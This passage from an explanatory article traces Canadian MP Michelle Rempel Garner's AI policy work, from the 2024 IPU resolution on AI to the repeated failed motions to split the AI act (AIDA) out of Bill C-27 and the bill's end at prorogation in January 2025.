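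That month the pair also sent comments to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. They complained that governments too often negotiate international agreements without properly consulting their legislatures, and then struggle to implement the agreements. Rempel Garner had objected to AIDA on similar grounds.

### What the resolution asks of parliaments

The IPU assembly adopted the resolution unanimously on 17 October 2024. In the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights* (2024), the assembly mainly asks parliaments to adopt or maintain strong legal frameworks for creating, deploying and using AI. These should require transparency, hold companies and public bodies accountable, and give victims some recourse. The assembly also wants parliaments to look for gaps in existing law and act against intimate deepfakes, which mostly target women and girls.

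Her influence is easiest to see in the points, several of the 25, that deal with how parliaments work. The assembly urges parliaments to give AI debates high priority and to keep their policies up to date as the technology advances. It recommends training for members and staff, specialised bodies, and new ways of talking with researchers and companies. A parliament that set up something like the emerging technology caucus would be following this advice.

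The resolution covers the dangers she described at the end of her April 2023 speech in much less depth. It mentions "risks to humanity" once, in general terms, and does not mention alignment, AI that surpasses human abilities or a pause in deployment. The assembly was more worried about discrimination, disinformation, inequality between rich and poor countries, and lobbying by big technology companies.

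More than 650 parliamentarians from 135 national parliaments attended, according to the Canadian Group of the IPU's news release *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union’s resolution* (2024). Unanimity among so many is impressive, but delegations could vote for the resolution without committing their governments to anything, because the text is not binding and states that any effort to regulate AI should respect national sovereignty.

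Rempel Garner stayed in Geneva for another day and, on 18 October, took part in an expert consultation on parliaments and digital policy, which the IPU ran with the UN Development Programme. Participants concluded that many parliaments know too little about the subject to make their own rules, which leaves members dependent on companies and lobbyists. They also warned that attempts at universal rules tend to reflect the experience of the most advanced countries. This complicates the global approach she had favoured in 2023. The official report by the Canadian Group of the IPU records that she participated actively, but not what she argued. Rob Oliphant, who had questioned her after the April 2023 speech, signed it as the group's president.

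In April 2026 the IPU's democracy committee called on parliaments to carry out a follow-up declaration from Kuala Lumpur, which has 13 recommendations for putting the 2024 resolution into practice. The committee noted in *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026) that more than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI by early 2026, through laws, specialised committees, inquiries or public consultations. It did not name them, and many would probably have acted without a resolution.

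## What happened to the attempts to take the AI part out of Bill C-27?

The House finished second reading of Bill C-27 on 24 April 2023, four days after Rempel Garner had asked it to shelve AIDA, and sent the bill to the Industry committee. Brian Masse of the NDP later recalled in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024) that his colleague Peter Julian had persuaded the Speaker to separate the AI part from the rest. Members therefore voted on AIDA separately, but they approved both it and the privacy parts, and the committee received a single bill.

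The committee could now divide the bill only if the House gave it the power. Over the next 20 months, MPs moved four motions to do this, and there is no record of a vote on any of them.

| Date | Moved by | Proposed division | How the debate ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 | Ryan Williams (Conservative) | Three bills: privacy, tribunal, AIDA | Time ran out |
| 30 November 2023 | Williams, seconded by Rempel Garner | Two bills: privacy with the tribunal, AIDA | Government motion, 171 to 145 |
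| 21 May 2024 | Williams | Two bills: privacy, tribunal with AIDA | Government motion, 172 to 145 |
| 10 December 2024 | Brian Masse (NDP) | Two bills: privacy with the tribunal, AIDA | Time ran out |

Any one of these motions would have given the committee the power to split the bill, but the committee would still have had to decide whether to use it. A split would have kept AIDA under consideration as a separate bill. This was less than Rempel Garner had asked for in April, but it would have let MPs reject or postpone AIDA without losing the privacy legislation.

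### The first attempt, June 2023

Williams moved the first motion, Motion 426, on 15 June 2023. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 214* (2023) lists Rick Perkins as the seconder. Perkins argued that the first two parts of the bill were a modest rewrite of a privacy bill from the previous Parliament, and that the Liberals had "bolted on" an unrelated AI act, AIDA. He said AIDA would let the minister define AI, set the rules, decide who had broken them and impose the fines. He called this "a total usurping of Parliament", according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*.

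Other Conservatives had different complaints. Williams said AIDA dealt with harm to individuals but left out collective harms, such as threats to democracy, and applied mainly to the private sector, so it missed government uses of AI. Dan Albas feared that the threat of criminal penalties under vague rules would drive AI companies to the United States. Perkins agreed and preferred that existing departments regulate AI in their own fields. The party could unite behind removing AIDA from the bill even though some members wanted a broader law and others a lighter one.

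Kevin Lamoureux, the parliamentary secretary to the government House leader, replied that the Conservatives wanted three bills so they could filibuster all three. He had expected the House to pass a child care bill that day, as it had only about 20 minutes of debate left. The Conservatives had already spent three hours of the sitting on a committee report about victims of crime, so he had some reason to be annoyed. Perkins answered that the government had itself waited months to bring Bill C-27 to debate.

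Yves Perron of the Bloc Québécois called the motion a stunt to delay the agenda, though he also blamed the government for managing its schedule badly. He understood the argument for dividing the bill but thought the committee, which he called "sovereign", should decide. The motion would have given the committee that choice. Rempel Garner did not speak, and the debate stopped at two o'clock, when the House moved on to members' statements.

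### 30 November 2023

Rempel Garner took a much larger part in the second attempt. She seconded Williams's new motion, according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 259* (2023). The motion no longer called for a separate tribunal bill, proposing instead one bill for privacy and the tribunal and another for AIDA.

She began by noting that it was the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. She said more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies were now integrating the technology, but nobody had put comprehensive rules in place for developing it or releasing it on a large scale. She repeated her printing-press comparison and said there should be "no partisan divide" over the motion.

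She asked members to think about AI in three "silos", which seem, from her speech and later answers, to be development, deployment and use. On development, she said very poorly paid workers in the global south had been exposed to violent child sexual abuse material while helping to train ChatGPT, and that no global standards prevented this. She also said Canada had no real standards to protect intellectual property used in training. On deployment, she repeated her comparison with drug trials. Her examples of use included deepfakes, autonomous weapons and "AI replacement workers".

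This list of problems was broader than the one she had given in April and included more about workers. Even a better version of AIDA could have had only a limited effect on labour conditions abroad and autonomous weapons, because both would need international agreements.

Her argument for splitting the bill was more practical. She said the government could proceed with the privacy part while it consulted industry, academics and civil society about AI and coordinated with trading partners, including the European Union, which was close to passing its own rules. She warned that a flaw in a hastily written AI law could affect millions of people and expose companies to class action lawsuits. She also quoted Barry Sookman, the lawyer who had criticised AIDA in the spring, as saying that it "sets a dangerous precedent".

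She was less careful with dates. She said the government had developed AIDA a year or a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, then later in the same debate said two years. The government tabled the bill less than six months before ChatGPT's release. Officials must have started drafting it earlier, but she gave no evidence of when.

She mentioned her IPU work, invited colleagues to join the emerging technology caucus, and praised the debate as non-partisan and collaborative. She then said she wanted the House to agree on the matter and vote on it, and moved "That the debate be now adjourned."

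### Would her motion have led to a vote?

Her own party requested a recorded vote on the adjournment, and she lost 112 to 203. The Deputy Speaker announced the result about 45 minutes after she moved to adjourn. Nearly all of the 112 were Conservatives. The Liberals, NDP and Bloc voted against her, including Anthony Housefather and Brian Masse, the two other MPs who co-chaired her caucus.

Lamoureux then accused the Conservatives of playing games, saying they opposed Bill C-27 and were using "yet another tactic" to filibuster it. Rempel Garner replied that he did not understand what the House had just voted on. If her motion had passed, she said, debate would have ended "so the question could have been put to the House" and "we could have split the bill". She told him to understand procedure better before casting aspersions on colleagues, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

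The House of Commons manual *The Process of Debate* contradicts her. When members adopt a motion to adjourn debate, they set the original motion aside and go on to the next item of business, but the original motion stays on the agenda and can come back at the next sitting. So if she had won, the House would have postponed the decision on dividing the bill.

Members had seen the same thing happen that morning, when Lamoureux moved, in exactly the same words, to adjourn a debate on the Royal Bank of Canada's takeover of HSBC's Canadian business. His motion passed by 174 to 143, and the House dropped the subject for the day without voting on the committee report it had been debating. Rempel Garner voted against the adjournment, and Williams complained that the government had shut down debate.

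A different motion, "That this question be now put", does lead to an immediate decision if the House adopts it, and members have used it before on instructions to committees. It might not have helped her much, because members can debate that motion at length and the government could still have interrupted by moving to other business.

It is hard to tell whether she made a mistake or was using a delaying tactic. She had been an MP for 12 years and had plenty of chances to learn the difference, but she had just asked for a vote and explained her motion as a way to get one. Either way, Lamoureux's charge has some support, because the motion used up 45 minutes that the government wanted for its own business. But he had used the same device himself that morning, and according to the manual, both governments and oppositions use such motions, sometimes to delay business and sometimes to speed it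 up.

After the vote, two Conservative colleagues asked her friendly questions. She told Damien Kurek that Canada was so far behind other countries on AI that it was losing talent and becoming an unstable place to invest. Tom Kmiec raised a more technical problem, that AI systems become "brittle" when companies train them on text and images made by other AI systems. She answered that the technology was changing faster than government or Parliament could respond and that this was no time for "typical theatrics", and she implored the House to split the bill.

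Lamoureux immediately moved that the House proceed to the orders of the day, which means going straight to government business. The NDP voted with the Liberals and the Bloc with the Conservatives, and the motion passed 171 to 145. The House then turned to the bill implementing the fall economic statement.

The Bloc voted both times to continue the debate, though it seems to have switched sides between the two votes. Rempel Garner's motion would have kept the proposal to divide the bill alive for another day. Lamoureux's motion to move to the orders of the day got rid of it, because under the House's rules, a motion that members are debating at that point drops off the agenda.

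Neither vote was on dividing the bill, so the 203 members who voted against her did not necessarily oppose a split. Masse voted with the government both times, and a year later he moved the same proposal.

### Was AIDA better than no law?

Outside the chamber, people argued about whether Canada could wait for a better law. Champagne, the minister responsible, said many people had praised the bill. Yoshua Bengio urged Parliament to regulate AI quickly. Rempel Garner answered in March 2024 that witnesses at the Industry committee had said otherwise.

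Rempel Garner and Bengio, who had been one of the experts at her IPU workshop that January, both thought the matter was urgent but differed on what to do. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous soon may accept a flawed law now and hope to fix it later. Rempel Garner thought a flawed law could itself do damage, and AIDA's rules were going to take years to arrive anyway.

Her colleagues' accounts of the committee's hearings mostly support her. In the November debate, Williams said he had recently asked seven witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten, and six had given it a one. Masse told the House in December 2024 that he had asked "witness after witness" whether to split the bill, and that the answer was a resounding yes, even from people who wanted an AI law. Both men were opposition MPs describing answers to their own questions, and Williams's seven witnesses were a small sample from a long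 study.

Masse also gave the other side some support, saying that certain witnesses admitted the bill was bad but would take anything over nothing. He added that most of them spoke for business interests. A witness could therefore have wanted Parliament to legislate quickly and still have thought poorly of AIDA, so both Champagne and Rempel Garner could have found people who agreed with them.

Champagne's claim of wide praise was harder to defend by the spring of 2024. On 24 April, organisations and individuals wrote to the minister asking the government to send AIDA back for public consultation and redrafting. The list of signatories Masse read out included Amnesty International's Canadian section, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, a large public-sector union and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank. Masse said that the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, not a usual ally of the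 NDP, also wanted Parliament to separate the AI and privacy parts.

By Williams's count, the government itself proposed 55 amendments to the bill, followed by 16 changes to those amendments. Lamoureux replied that governments often amend their bills at committee, including under Stephen Harper, and that this did not make a bill flawed. His general point is fair, but 55 amendments is a lot. Masse complained that Champagne first brought his amendments to the committee only as ideas, without legal wording for members to study.

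### The third attempt, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, Williams tried again, seconded by Perkins. This time his motion put the privacy act in one bill and moved the tribunal into the other with AIDA, according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 314* (2024). In his speech, Williams seemed to describe the old version, which kept the tribunal with the privacy act. The new grouping made some sense, though, because the tribunal had become one of the main obstacles to agreement. Critics thought the tribunal would weaken the Privacy Commissioner by letting political appointees overrule the office.

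Williams said that AIDA was so flawed that it was holding up the privacy act. But he also told the House that the committee was only just getting through the privacy definitions in the first part, as transcribed in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #314 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. If so, the AI part was not the immediate cause of the delay. He added that the Liberals had been filibustering their own bill for four meetings because they disliked an opposition proposal to treat people's financial data as sensitive information.

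He did have newer examples of what AI could do. He mentioned fraudsters who imitated children's voices to get money from their parents, and Scarlett Johansson's complaint that week about a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers. He said the Conservatives wanted to stop computers from imitating people without their express consent.

Lamoureux answered that he knew of Conservatives using AI only once, to produce more than 20,000 amendments to hold up another bill. He said splitting Bill C-27 would give them two bills to filibuster instead of one. About half an hour into the debate, he again moved to proceed to the orders of the day, and won the vote 172 to 145. The NDP supported the government and the Bloc sided with the Conservatives, as in November. Rempel Garner voted against ending the debate.

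### The NDP takes up the idea

Masse made the last attempt on 10 December 2024. The NDP had ended its agreement with the Liberals in September and no longer had the same reason to help them stop debates. His motion had the same wording as the one Rempel Garner had seconded a year earlier, according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 386* (2024).

His reasons differed from hers. He wanted to rescue the privacy act, which he thought the government should have finished before starting on AI. He said that in 2022, before Rempel Garner's speech on AIDA, he had asked Champagne to separate the two. He blamed both large parties for the deadlock and complained that the committee was still waiting for amendments the minister had promised.

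The Bloc's Sébastien Lemire came closer to Rempel Garner's argument. He said Bill C-27 was out of date almost as soon as it was introduced, because ChatGPT appeared right afterwards, and he asked why the government had not brought in a new version. Lemire had responded warmly to her first ChatGPT speech, but he did not mention her in this debate, and he had also sat on the Industry committee during its study. Rempel Garner did not speak in the debate.

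Lamoureux gave a better reason than before for keeping the bill together. He said that if the House split it, one part might never pass, even if that part only set up a framework. He also pointed out that the government had just launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which studies the risks of AI and did not depend on AIDA for its existence.

By December 2024, both parts of the bill were close to failing together, so his argument was much weaker. But a split might not have saved the privacy act. Masse told the House that the parties still could not agree on the tribunal, and his motion kept the tribunal and the privacy act in the same bill, whereas Williams's motions of June 2023 and May 2024 would have separated them. Members' statements cut off the debate at two o'clock, as they had in June 2023.

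### The end of the bill, and after

Bill C-27 died less than four weeks later. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the session and, with it, all government bills that had not passed. The Industry committee had not finished its work on C-27. A crisis in the Liberal Party had brought about the result Rempel Garner wanted for AIDA, but the privacy reforms she had hoped to keep were lost too.

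By then she had introduced her own bill. Bill C-412, from September 2024, was mainly about protecting children online, and it would have put duties on the companies that run online platforms. Its clearest AI provision would have extended the crime of publishing someone's intimate images without consent to cover deepfakes. This approach was much narrower than AIDA's, because it dealt with one harm that people already understood and would have put the rule in the Criminal Code, with Parliament deciding what it covered. The bill did not address the safety testing or alignment problems she had raised in 2023, and it did not become law.

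The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May. Solomon soon said he would emphasize regulation less and the economic benefits of AI more. The government began work on a new national AI strategy, and the House ethics committee began studying AI and its regulation. Rempel Garner had asked for committee studies in April 2023, but there is no sign that this study came from her request.
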